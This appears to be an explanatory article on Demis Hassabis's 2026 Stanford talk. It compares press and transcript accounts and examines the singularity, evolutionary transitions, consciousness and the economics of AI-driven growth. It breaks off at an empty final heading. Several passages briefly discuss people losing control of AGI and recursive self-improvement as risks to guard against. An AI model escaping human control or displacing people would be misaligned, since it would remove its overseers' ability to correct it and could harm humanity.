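# Demis Hassabis's May 2026 Stanford talk on AI as a "species-level transition"

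## What happened at Stanford, and what did Hassabis say?

On May 22, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Google DeepMind, held a public conversation with Stanford University's president, Jonathan Levin, at its Graduate School of Business. They discussed Hassabis's career, the technology his company builds and the rules he thinks that technology needs, and three students asked questions near the end. A week later, the student newspaper reported that Hassabis had called AI a "species-level transition" with "little margin for error". The School's own transcript, published in June, contains neither phrase.

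### Hassabis, DeepMind and the Stanford series

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and developed video games in the 1990s before becoming a neuroscientist. In his doctoral research, he showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory, also lose the ability to imagine new scenes in detail. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, as Gizmodo recounted. DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

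His aim throughout has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he defines fairly strictly, though others use it loosely. The summary of a 2026 interview, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, gives his definition as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. A program that beats every human at chess or protein prediction does not qualify if it fails at other things people can do. He also told the publication Big Technology that learning is "almost a defining feature" of AGI. When the interviewer asked whether a system with a lot of hand-coded knowledge could count, Hassabis first said no. He then allowed that a system might count if it combines a learning network with conventional search methods, as AlphaFold does.

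Frontier labs are companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Google DeepMind is one, and its best-known rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic.

The talk was part of AI@GSB, a programme founded by four MBA students that teaches business students to use AI in their work. Byrne (2026), in *The New MBA Arms Race*, traced it to an April 2025 class in which a guest speaker demonstrated AI research tools and one of the founders, Jenni Steiger, concluded that the job market she would return to had changed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI@GSB* now describes it as a dean's initiative and lists other speakers, such as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. In April 2026, Poets&Quants (2026) published a programme that listed a "fireside chat" between Hassabis and Levin. Stanford's medical school co-hosted the talk.

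The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight on Friday, May 29, and placed the talk "last Friday", which is May 22. Levin's remarks fit that date. He told Hassabis that he had been in the news "earlier this week" for saying that we are in "the foothills of the singularity", and Semafor reported that Hassabis said this at Google's I/O conference on Tuesday, May 19.

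When he spoke at Stanford, Hassabis was the head of Google DeepMind, one of the competitors he described. On August 5, 2026, he and Sundar Pichai, who heads Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced that he would stop running the lab day to day. They told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he was becoming chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the lab. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the move in the context of Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

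### The conversation

McDowell (2026), a producer at the School, published the fullest record, a transcript, on June 18 with a podcast of the event. Levin began by asking what connected chess, games, science and business. Hassabis answered that he had wanted to work on AGI since his teens and had used each earlier occupation toward that goal. Chess taught him to break an ambitious plan into manageable steps, and the games industry taught him to combine creative work with engineering on a large scale.

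He then recalled the two-step business plan that DeepMind took to British investors in 2010. The first step was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding intelligence in the process. The second was to use it "to solve everything else", which for him meant the big questions of science and medicine. The investors were confused. When Levin asked how the plan was going, Hassabis said its broad outline had gone "unbelievably well".

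DeepMind started with Atari games from the 1970s and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. In Pong, the simplest of the games, the program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, not the ball's position or speed. For months it could not win a point. DeepMind was running out of the couple of million dollars it had raised, and Hassabis wondered whether he was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon whole games. Later work building on this led to AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 with strategies that professional players had never found. Hassabis had been waiting for a machine to come up with something new before he turned to science, and the AlphaFold project began as soon as the team got home from the match.

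Levin then asked why DeepMind had given AlphaFold's results away. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 structures, while some 200 million proteins were known. Hassabis thought the problem resembled Go because both have too many possibilities to check one by one, but a network can learn from examples which ones look promising and steer the search towards them. The finished system took seconds per protein, so DeepMind ran it on all 200 million and put the predictions in a free database at the European Bioinformatics Institute, with a confidence estimate for each part of each structure.

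His main reason was that DeepMind alone could have followed up only a small fraction of the uses. About three million researchers in 190 countries now work with the predictions. He also felt indebted to structural biologists, whose public data had been used to train the first version. He said Google's executives had readily agreed, and he doubted that every company would have. He conceded that the predictions might have been worth billions of dollars.

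Alphabet gave up income from the database but kept a way to earn from drugs through Isomorphic Labs, which builds on AlphaFold and hopes to cut drug discovery from years to months. According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis saw the real commercial opportunity there, downstream of the basic science. The decision was still generous, and Hassabis came back to it three times later in the talk, as a model of what AI ought to deliver to the public, as an example of a benefit that did not require AGI, and in reply to a student who asked about poorer countries.

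Levin next raised the "foothills" remark. According to McDowell's transcript, Hassabis said he expects AGI to arrive in about 2030, give or take a year, and to open "a new human era". He had chosen a strong word deliberately because he thinks society has little time to prepare. His sense of the moment had changed partly because of progress in agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. He thought they had become useful in people's daily work in 2026.

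Surveys show that Americans view AI negatively, and Levin asked Hassabis what he made of that. Hassabis replied that the public is right to be concerned and that AI can be used for both good and harm. He compared the scale of the disruption he expected to that of the Industrial Revolution. He partly blamed his peers for the public's negative view, arguing that they speak with too much certainty and may have other motives, such as raising money. He said young people in India are enthusiastic because they can now use much the same tools as people in Silicon Valley. To improve public opinion, he thought the industry should cure cancer instead of talking about it, and that there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now.

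Hassabis was most pessimistic when he discussed competition. If he could have chosen, scientists would have built AGI in a shared research institute like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have supplied cures and other benefits in the meantime. He had not foreseen how well transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, would learn language from internet text alone. The success of chatbots built on them ended his hope for a shared institute by turning AI into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering. The result, he said, is perhaps the most ferocious competition there has ever been, with a race between the United States and China on top of it. He reported that lab leaders do talk to each other about safety and that none of them wants a catastrophe.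 But he described them as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting, because a lab that takes extra time to make a model safer loses ground to one that just releases it.

Hassabis wanted "some form of government involvement", but he thought the speed of change made AI hard to regulate. A rule written two years earlier, he said, would almost certainly have aimed at the wrong thing. He thought regulation should be light and "fleet-footed", follow the actual risks as they change, and draw on what the leading labs see in their own work. He admitted that leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of necessary checks, because the science is unsettled. He promised to set out his own ideas later in the year and did so in a July 14 proposal, which Axios described in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global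 AI watchdog* (2026).

During student questions, a second-year business student asked how the benefits of AI would reach Africa and the rest of the Global South. Hassabis pointed to work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, whose researchers can start from AlphaFold's predicted structures and go straight to looking for drugs. He said his dream is that, if Isomorphic can cut the cost of developing a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, profits from drugs for diseases of rich countries will pay for cures that earn nothing. Isomorphic has yet to show such savings.

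When a student from the sustainability school asked about AI's effects on society, Hassabis appealed to other disciplines. He complained that economists keep asking where AI shows up in gross domestic product when they should be planning for a post-scarcity world, where resources no longer limit what people can have. He said harder questions about meaning and purpose would follow the economic ones, and he wanted philosophers to work on them. He called himself "a cautious optimist".

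The last student asked Hassabis what he held sacred and did not want AI to touch, and he named consciousness. He thinks that current systems are not conscious and that intelligence does not require consciousness. He wants developers to build AI as a tool first, use it to define consciousness rigorously, and only then let society decide whether to make machines that seem conscious. Levin closed by asking for career advice. Hassabis told the students to keep studying mathematics and science, to learn what the current tools can do, and to ignore anyone who says the future is already decided.

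### Where the two records differ

The Stanford Daily and McDowell's transcript both include the two-step plan, the Pong story, the gift of AlphaFold's predictions, the "foothills" line and the view that the public is "right to be concerned". Several of the most striking claims appear in only one of the two.

| Claim | The Stanford Daily, May 29 | McDowell's transcript, June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a "species-level transition" | Quoted | Absent. Nearest: "a new human era" |
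| "Little margin for error" over the next decade | Quoted | Absent. Nearest: the next few years are "very critical" |
| Open-source AI has a "bad actor problem" | Quoted | Absent, with no discussion of open-source AI |
| Nuclear weapons and climate change as precedents | Paraphrased | Absent. Climate is a problem AI may help to solve |
| More international coordination on regulation within five to ten years | Paraphrased | Absent. He hopes for cooperation among lab leaders |
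| A factor of ten | Speed only, of technology now | "10 times the impact" and "10 times faster" |
| The labs' prisoners' dilemma | Absent | Present |
| Style of regulation | "Smart, targeted" | "Smart", dynamic, "fleet-footed" |

The newspaper also reports several other remarks that are not in the transcript. In its account, Hassabis recommended periodic independent evaluations of AI models, imagined an agent that books a week's holiday across 20 websites, and estimated that producing AlphaFold's output by hand would have taken 10,000 Ph.D.s. He said he did not want an AI friend, and he considered empathy, mentorship and the inspiring side of teaching to be human work. He ended by warning against becoming a "passive recipient of the technology".

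The transcript does not prove that the reporter made it up. The School warns that the transcript is automated and lightly edited, and may contain errors or omissions. For example, Seoul appears as "SOL", the year 2030 as "20, 30", and one student seems to greet "Dennis". Such errors could obscure a phrase but could hardly have removed several complete answers, so if Hassabis gave those answers on stage, someone must have cut them.

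There is some evidence that the podcast was cut. The newspaper reports that Sarah Soule, the School's dean, introduced Hassabis, but the podcast transcript contains no such introduction. Recall's *A Conversation with Demis Hassabis, Co-Founder and CEO of Google DeepMind* (2026), a machine-made summary of the School's video, includes opening remarks on AI and human flourishing. It then follows the transcript from the first question to the career advice, and it contains none of the five claims that only the newspaper reported. This is weak evidence, because a summary can easily drop a phrase. The Chinese technology outlet TMTPost published a full translation of the video on June 24 under the title *诺奖得主斯坦福对谈全景还原*, with a long introduction that quotes Hassabis on the 2030 date, the Industrial Revolution, regulation and consciousness. The five claims do not appear there either, so the newspaper's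 article remains their only known source.

The School may have shortened the conversation before releasing the video and podcast, or the reporter may have drawn on something Hassabis said elsewhere. Editing would explain the discrepancy over the question about what AI should not touch, since half of an answer covering both friendship and consciousness could have been cut. The published record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

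Neither The Stanford Daily nor Stanford Graduate School of Business is fully reliable on exact wording. The Daily reports that DeepMind's program failed to win a game of Pong, but in the transcript it failed to win a point. The article also calls AlphaGo a "goal" model, presumably a slip for Go. The School's programme page quotes Hassabis as saying "We have a massive capability overhang right now", meaning that people use only a little of what current tools can do. In the transcript he makes the same point in different and more halting words. One point in favour of the phrase "species-level transition" is that the Daily put it in its headline and added no correction, though it updated the article a little over an hour after publication.

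Some of the unmatched claims also fit what Hassabis has said elsewhere. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, then asked how to stop bad actors from repurposing the technology. That is very close to the "bad actor problem" and makes the newspaper's report of his view credible, but it does not establish that he used those words on May 22. "Species-level transition" and "little margin for error" are best read as a student reporter's quotations from a single source. They probably convey his meaning, though their exact wording is less certain.

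Both records include the factor of ten, but they apply it to different things. The Stanford Daily wrote that technology is advancing about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, which is a claim about the present. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis describes a future change with ten times the impact, over a decade instead of a century, and the School's introduction explicitly ties the figure to AGI. Slow economic growth in 2026 would count against the newspaper's version but not against the forecast in the transcript, because Hassabis expected AGI to be about four years away.

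## What does it mean to call AI a "species-level transition"?

Neither record of the Stanford talk contains a definition of "species-level transition". The only context in The Stanford Daily is that Hassabis thought AI was entering a period unlike earlier technological shifts. The phrase could mean at least four things:

- AI will affect every human being, as climate change does.
- AI will begin a new era of human history.
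- People and AI will combine into a new kind of living whole, which evolutionary biologists would call a major transition.
- A second kind of mind will arrive and may displace the first.

If "species-level transition" means a change that affects everyone, it is a reason for international rules, but if it means a possible successor to humanity, it is a reason to ask whether anyone should build it. Hassabis said enough at Stanford, and in the essay he published in July, to test both readings.

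### A change that reaches everyone

Hassabis clearly believed AI would reach everyone. In McDowell's transcript, he says it will "affect all of humanity" and that the benefits must not go to a few companies or nations. He wrote in his July proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that the technology would "affect the entire planet", and gave this as a reason for shared international standards. Nuclear weapons and climate change, the precedents the newspaper reported, also endanger people who had no part in creating them.

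Reach alone is a weak reading of "species-level", though. Mobile phones have reached most of the world's people, yet Hassabis wrote in the July essay that not even the internet or mobile technology compares with AGI, which is "much more akin to the discovery of electricity or fire".

Electricity changed work, cities and how people used the night, but it left human biology much as it was. Fire may have altered the species itself. Richard Wrangham argued in *Catching Fire* (2009) that cooking let our ancestors draw more energy from food, which allowed smaller guts and larger brains. Archaeologists dispute this because the secure evidence of regular fire use is much more recent than those changes.

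Hassabis did not say which effect he had in mind. His next remark was that people have "found a way to make sand think", which sounds more like wonder at the discovery than a claim about evolution. The remark also points to a limit of comparing AI to fire or electricity, neither of which can plan.

### The "foothills of the singularity"

Three days before the Stanford talk, Hassabis closed Google's I/O conference by saying that people would one day look back and realise they had been standing in the foothills of the singularity. This is the best evidence for reading "species-level transition" as a new era of human history. It was an odd ending to a product event, and Semafor described the day as constantly switching between announcements and much larger changes. Levin joked at Stanford that Google's press team might not have been thrilled.

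In his reply, Hassabis distinguished AGI from the singularity, two terms people often confuse. He described AGI as the technology and the singularity as the era "in and around" its arrival, and he associated the idea of the singularity with science fiction. He used "foothills" fairly modestly, to mean that several technologies he had expected later were starting to work together but a lot remained to be done.

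He also meant the line to provoke. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, published the week after the conference, he said he had used "a little bit provocative" terms, partly to make governments and economists prepare. It would therefore be a mistake to read a precise theory into the line. But he repeated it in the July essay, where he explained it as "the dawning of a new age for humanity".

Hassabis gave the idea of a new age some content. He told the Stanford audience that AGI, if we get the technology right, could bring the first non-zero-sum world in human existence, where a gain for some need not be a loss for others. Such a world, he said, would need a new kind of economic system. In July he also asked how "even the human condition itself" might change, which goes beyond economics but still assumes that humans will exist.

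The wording closest to "species-level" in the School's podcast comes from Jennifer Aaker, the Stanford professor who arranged the conversation. She says in her introduction that choices made now may alter "the nature of human existence", and that Hassabis may understand this better than anyone. This is one sympathetic listener's understanding of him and can't establish what he meant.

### The older singularity and the intelligence explosion

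Other writers have used "singularity" to mean something more specific and more alarming. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computing, about technological progress accelerating towards a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for example by growing without limit.

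I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

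Whether the process explodes depends on how the difficulty of each improvement compares with the ability gained from the last. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds two years, so in theory ability becomes infinite within two years. If every doubling takes a year, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes longer than the last, because the easy ideas run out or experiments cannot go faster, progress slows even though machines do all the research. Physical limits would stop the growth in the first case, but perhaps only after ability had risen a very long way.

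Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the idea famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected the human era to end shortly after the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Hassabis's date for AGI falls at the end of that window, but the singularity he described at Stanford begins a new human era.

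Hassabis's version does not require an intelligence explosion either. AGI that stayed near human ability could still change the world if companies could run millions of copies cheaply. But he does take recursive self-improvement seriously, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. He told Axios that all the leading labs are "quite focused" on it and that it brings risks as well as faster research. In May he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but the systems were not yet improving on their own. In July he listed control of "recursively self-improving systems" among the problems on the horizon.

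In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), Tim Genewein, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, similarly treats self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms and better coordination among agents. Superintelligence could therefore arrive without a self-improving machine of the kind Good described.

News coverage tends to leave out these distinctions. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quoted the "foothills" line while discussing the possible opening stages of an "intelligence explosion" beyond human understanding or control. Hassabis shares some of that worry, but he didn't define the word that way.

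### Could people and AI become one organism?

A biologist may instead associate "species-level transition" with the theory of major evolutionary transitions, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). In a typical transition, things that could once reproduce independently become able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The parts often specialise, and new ways of passing on information appear.

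Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another cell. Its descendants lost most of their genes and can no longer survive outside cells. Much later, single cells joined to form animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry ended their list with human societies and language, so they thought our lineage had already gone through one transition.

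Some biologists now ask whether AI could be part of another evolutionary transition. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's argument that humans and AI could one day form a new kind of evolutionary individual. They see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in the feedback between people and AI, and think governance will affect whether the integration remains cooperative. Rainey also warns that biologists could overlook such a transition because the future parts of an individual may at first look like products or subordinate tools.

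That is a fair warning against assuming that calling AI a "tool" settles the matter. But dependence alone is weak evidence of a transition. People and cultivated wheat depend on each other, yet they remain two species. A transition in the strict sense would require people and AI systems to reproduce as a unit, so that natural selection acted on the combination. At present, people have children without AI models, and companies train the models separately.

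Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the idea more loosely in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units that could think together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and then writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy. They expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, and they call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

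Part of their evidence comes from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers found that these steps resemble a debate in which different perspectives question and correct each other. They deliberately strengthened this pattern and showed that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. The pattern also grew when training rewarded a model only for correct answers.

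This is good evidence that internal argument helps a model reason. It is much weaker evidence against a single dominant AI, because the whole debate takes place inside one model. A company or government could also direct a large society of agents towards one goal. Evans and colleagues cite Vinge for the older picture, but Vinge listed large computer networks together with their users among the routes to superhuman intelligence.

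Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) took the argument further in September in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They describe the major transitions in life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, as highly social, and suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. Mark Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their remark that an agent only "appears singular", by which they mean that it is a shifting combination of several models with the tools and stored memories they use. They also argue that a well-organised group of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts much of this but objects that a named person must still answer for the whole system.

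Such a group could be a new unit of thought without being a new unit of reproduction. Cities and companies already fit that description, and biologists do not usually call them organisms. The September essay therefore supports an evolutionary analogy more than an evolutionary transition in the strict sense.

The essay is also poor evidence of what Hassabis meant four months earlier. It appeared on the DeepMind Institute website, a platform for writing about a world with AGI. Hassabis introduced the platform with Shane Legg and the essay's co-author James Manyika, but the site carries a disclaimer that its pieces reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view. Hassabis's own remarks suggest he did not mean a merger. In the biological cases, the parts give up much of their independence to the whole, whereas he urged students to strengthen their own agency.

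### A second kind of mind

Displacement is the reading closest to Good and Vinge, and some of what Hassabis and his company have written supports it. A safeguard to "maintain control" of AI systems makes sense only if people might lose control. In its summary of a 145-page DeepMind safety paper, Fortune (2025) wrote that human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity". The passage it quoted was more careful. The researchers gave existential risks as clear examples of severe harm, then wrote that they expected AGI could pose a potential risk of severe harm. They took the possibility of extinction seriously but did not predict it.

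Hassabis likewise treats the loss of human control as a danger that good engineering and enough time can avert. He says AGI will likely serve people as the "ultimate tool for science". The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* criticizes current stories about AI for allowing only two roles, a master that dominates people or a subservient tool, and reports on a working group that explored symbiosis as an alternative. Hassabis mostly keeps to those two roles, since he hopes AI will be a tool and wants safeguards against it becoming a master.

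### Consciousness and the "second Rubicon"

At the end of the Stanford talk, Hassabis allowed that people might one day create something more than a tool. In his answer about consciousness, he separated two steps. The first is to build tools, which would already amount to AGI. The second is to make entities that at least seem conscious, which would mean crossing a "second Rubicon". Society should consider whether to take that step only once researchers can test systems against a rigorous definition. Crossing the Rubicon means taking an irreversible step, a reference to the river Caesar crossed in 49 BC, which started a civil war. Hassabis did not name the first Rubicon, but he evidently meant AGI.

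The plan depends above all on his view that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable", so that a developer can build one without the other. Some examples support this view. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person could, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. The human brain also does much of its work, such as keeping a sentence grammatical, outside awareness. But these are narrow abilities, and Hassabis defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. According to global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, a mental content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including memory and planning. An agent with general abilities might need a similar arrangement, and it could then be conscious whether or not anyone chose to make it so.

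Other theories fit Hassabis's view better. Some philosophers and neuroscientists tie consciousness to living bodies, or to a physical structure that ordinary computers lack. On their views, a machine could be as intelligent as a person and feel nothing. Hassabis may well be right that consciousness is "a choice", but this is still disputed.

It also seems inconsistent with how he began the same answer. He described human minds as approximate Turing machines, after Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He concluded that AI systems will be equally general. He made an exception for quantum phenomena, but an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though very slowly. If the mind is a computation, it is unclear why a machine that does all of the mind's intelligent work would lack consciousness. Hassabis could reply that different computations,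 some conscious and some not, can do the same work. He would then need a way to tell them apart, which he hopes the tools will provide.

He also assumes that the tools have no experiences. He presented this as his "feeling" about current systems and acknowledged that others disagree. Asking the systems does not help much, because developers influence how a chatbot talks about itself. Hassabis noticed that the labs' differing opinions show in their products. If he is wrong, the plan fails from the start, because people would be using conscious beings to research whether such beings should exist.

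Hassabis thinks research could produce the definition he wants, and science has replaced vague ideas of heat and life with much better ones. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that consciousness is harder, because a complete account of what a brain or machine does would still not explain why any of it feels like something. Researchers can check a theory against what people report, but a machine trained on human writing can produce the same reports without the experience. Some critics would not accept any test based on behaviour. An essay published by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, describes people who deny that AI models can be intelligent whatever they do, and who are even less willing to speak of consciousness.

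The last assumption is political: that society can make the decision, as Hassabis wants. A single company could make a chatbot that seems conscious, and some users already believe theirs is. Making a chatbot seem conscious is much easier than making one that is, and might only require making it warmer and more personal. Hassabis did not say who would stop other companies from going ahead. The order he proposes is still sensible, because it is easier to delay a decision about such entities than to undo it once they exist.

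### What should stay human

In remarks that only The Stanford Daily reported, Hassabis discussed friendship, empathy and teaching in everyday life. As an example, he said an AI tutor might get a student "80% there in terms of knowledge" but could not replace the human element.

If minds are as computable as Hassabis told the same audience, it is hard to see why a machine could never do this work, or at least imitate it convincingly. His view is easier to defend as a preference about how people should live. A student may want encouragement from someone who has struggled with the same subject, however well a program can phrase it. The newspaper's last quotation from him also reads as advice. He says people "should always maintain their sense of meaning" and decide for themselves what to focus their lives on.

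That advice fits a new era of human history that affects everyone, which is the meaning his words best support. It makes little sense if humans are about to become parts of a larger organism or give way to a successor. He regarded displacement as a risk to prevent, and neither the Stanford records nor the July essay contains any sign that he meant a biological merger.

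## Is AI an Industrial Revolution ten times larger and ten times faster?

Hassabis had been making this comparison for at least nine months before his Stanford talk. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) quotes an August 2025 Guardian interview in which he expected a change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". By April 2026 he had dropped the "maybe". On the 20VC podcast, he described the change as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. At Stanford he multiplied the two numbers to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", which he said was probably an underestimate, according to McDowell's transcript.

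He did not say in any of these remarks what would be ten times larger, and publications have interpreted the comparison differently. The Decoder's headline describes ten industrial revolutions in one decade. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in an AI-generated article titled *诺奖得主哈萨比斯称AGI影响为工业革命10倍* (2026), described an era of upheaval at a hundred times the speed, which turns a claim about size and speed into one about speed alone.

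Output per person is a sensible measure to start with, because historians have estimated it for Britain during the Industrial Revolution and governments publish the figures needed to track it today.

### Output and wages in Britain, 1760–1860

Growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6% a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts lowered that estimate to about 0.5% in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), and put growth between 1760 and 1800 at about 0.2%. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but they were small parts of an economy that was still mostly farming, building and hand trades.

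Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later rebuilt the figures sector by sector in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015). They estimate that output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, rose from about $1,700 in 1750 to $2,100 in 1800 and $3,000 in 1850, a gain of roughly three quarters in a century. Growth sped up over the period, so a doubling between 1760 and 1860 is a slightly generous but convenient baseline.

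It leaves out one of the revolution's main achievements. Britain's population roughly tripled over the same hundred years, so total output rose five- or sixfold. In earlier centuries, such population growth would probably have made people poorer.

Workers waited a long time to share fully in the gains from the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. Much of the difference went to profits. Between 1840 and 1900 wages rose faster, by 123% compared with 90% for output per worker. Allen argued that the new industries needed a lot of capital, which had to come from profits because workers could save very little. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show an earlier recovery, so historians still disagree about how long the pause lasted.

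Hassabis has conceded that the Industrial Revolution did not share its gains equally, as PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* reported. If AI repeated Allen's sixty-year lag ten times faster, wages would trail output for only six years, but people's working lives would be as long as before. The number of handloom cotton weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in 1820 to about 40,000 in 1850. Even over thirty years the decline caused great hardship, but many older weavers could retire and many of their children could choose other work. If it had happened over three years, almost all the displaced weavers would have had to find new jobs at once.

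### Three versions of the claim

If output grows at a constant rate g, it is (1 + g)^n times as large after n years. Doubling in a century requires a g of 2^(1/100) − 1, or about 0.7% a year. The table shows three ways to make that ten times faster, two of which also make it ten times larger.

| Version of the claim | Output per person after ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| British baseline: a doubling in a century | 1.07 times | 0.7% |
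| The same doubling in a decade | 2 times | 7% |
| Ten times the gain in a decade | 11 times | 27% |
| Ten doublings in a decade | 1,024 times | 100% |

The third row gives eleven because Britain's gain was 100% of its starting income. Ten times that gain is ten times the starting income, and adding the starting income itself makes eleven.

Hassabis's "hundred X" is inconsistent with the simple doubling but fits both of the others. If income rises elevenfold, the economy's average yearly gain, as a share of its starting income, is a hundred times Britain's. If income doubles ten times, it doubles every year instead of every century, which is also a hundred times as fast. But ten doublings leave the economy 93 times as rich as an elevenfold rise does.

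Japan's economy grew by more than 7% a year in the 1960s and China's did so for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Such growth would be extraordinary in the United States, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run. No large economy has ever grown by 27% a year. Guyana grew by more than 60% in 2022, but it is a small country that had just begun exporting large amounts of offshore oil.

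A thousandfold rise in output would be hard to power on Earth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach 20,000 terawatts, around a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. People would have to get far more value from each unit of energy or produce much of their output off the planet.

Output is also a poor measure of some of the benefits Hassabis cares about most. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services mainly at the prices people pay, so the free AlphaFold database adds almost nothing to it directly. William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that standard price indexes had missed most of the fall in the cost of artificial light since 1800, so official figures understated how much better off people had become. Science could therefore advance ten times as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution while measured output only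 doubled, so Hassabis would have to choose a measure before his claim could be judged right or wrong.

### How automation could make growth explode

Economists do have models in which growth of 27% a year is possible. They usually start with a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes from what it has. In a common version,

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26%, because each worker can make use of only so many machines. This is why rich countries cannot keep growing quickly just by investing more.

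If machines could do everything that workers do, the economy could build its own labour force, and doubling the machines would double output. The equation becomes Y = A × K. Capital then grows each year by s × A − d, where s is the share of output reinvested and d is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose s is 30% and d is 5%. If machines produce a third of their own value each year (A = 1/3), growth is 5%. If AI and robots become so cheap that they produce their full value in a year (A = 1), growth is 25%. Any further improvement in technology raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating.

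Research could add a second feedback loop. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. The number of human researchers cannot keep growing at that pace, but a richer economy could build more AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it richer still. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that in some versions of their model, full automation produces infinite output in a finite time. This is Good's intelligence explosion applied to a whole economy, and physical limits would eventually stop it too.

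Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave this argument a historical basis in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). For most of human history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth gradually sped up. That loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because companies can copy them as fast as they can build the chips to run them.

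### What could hold it back

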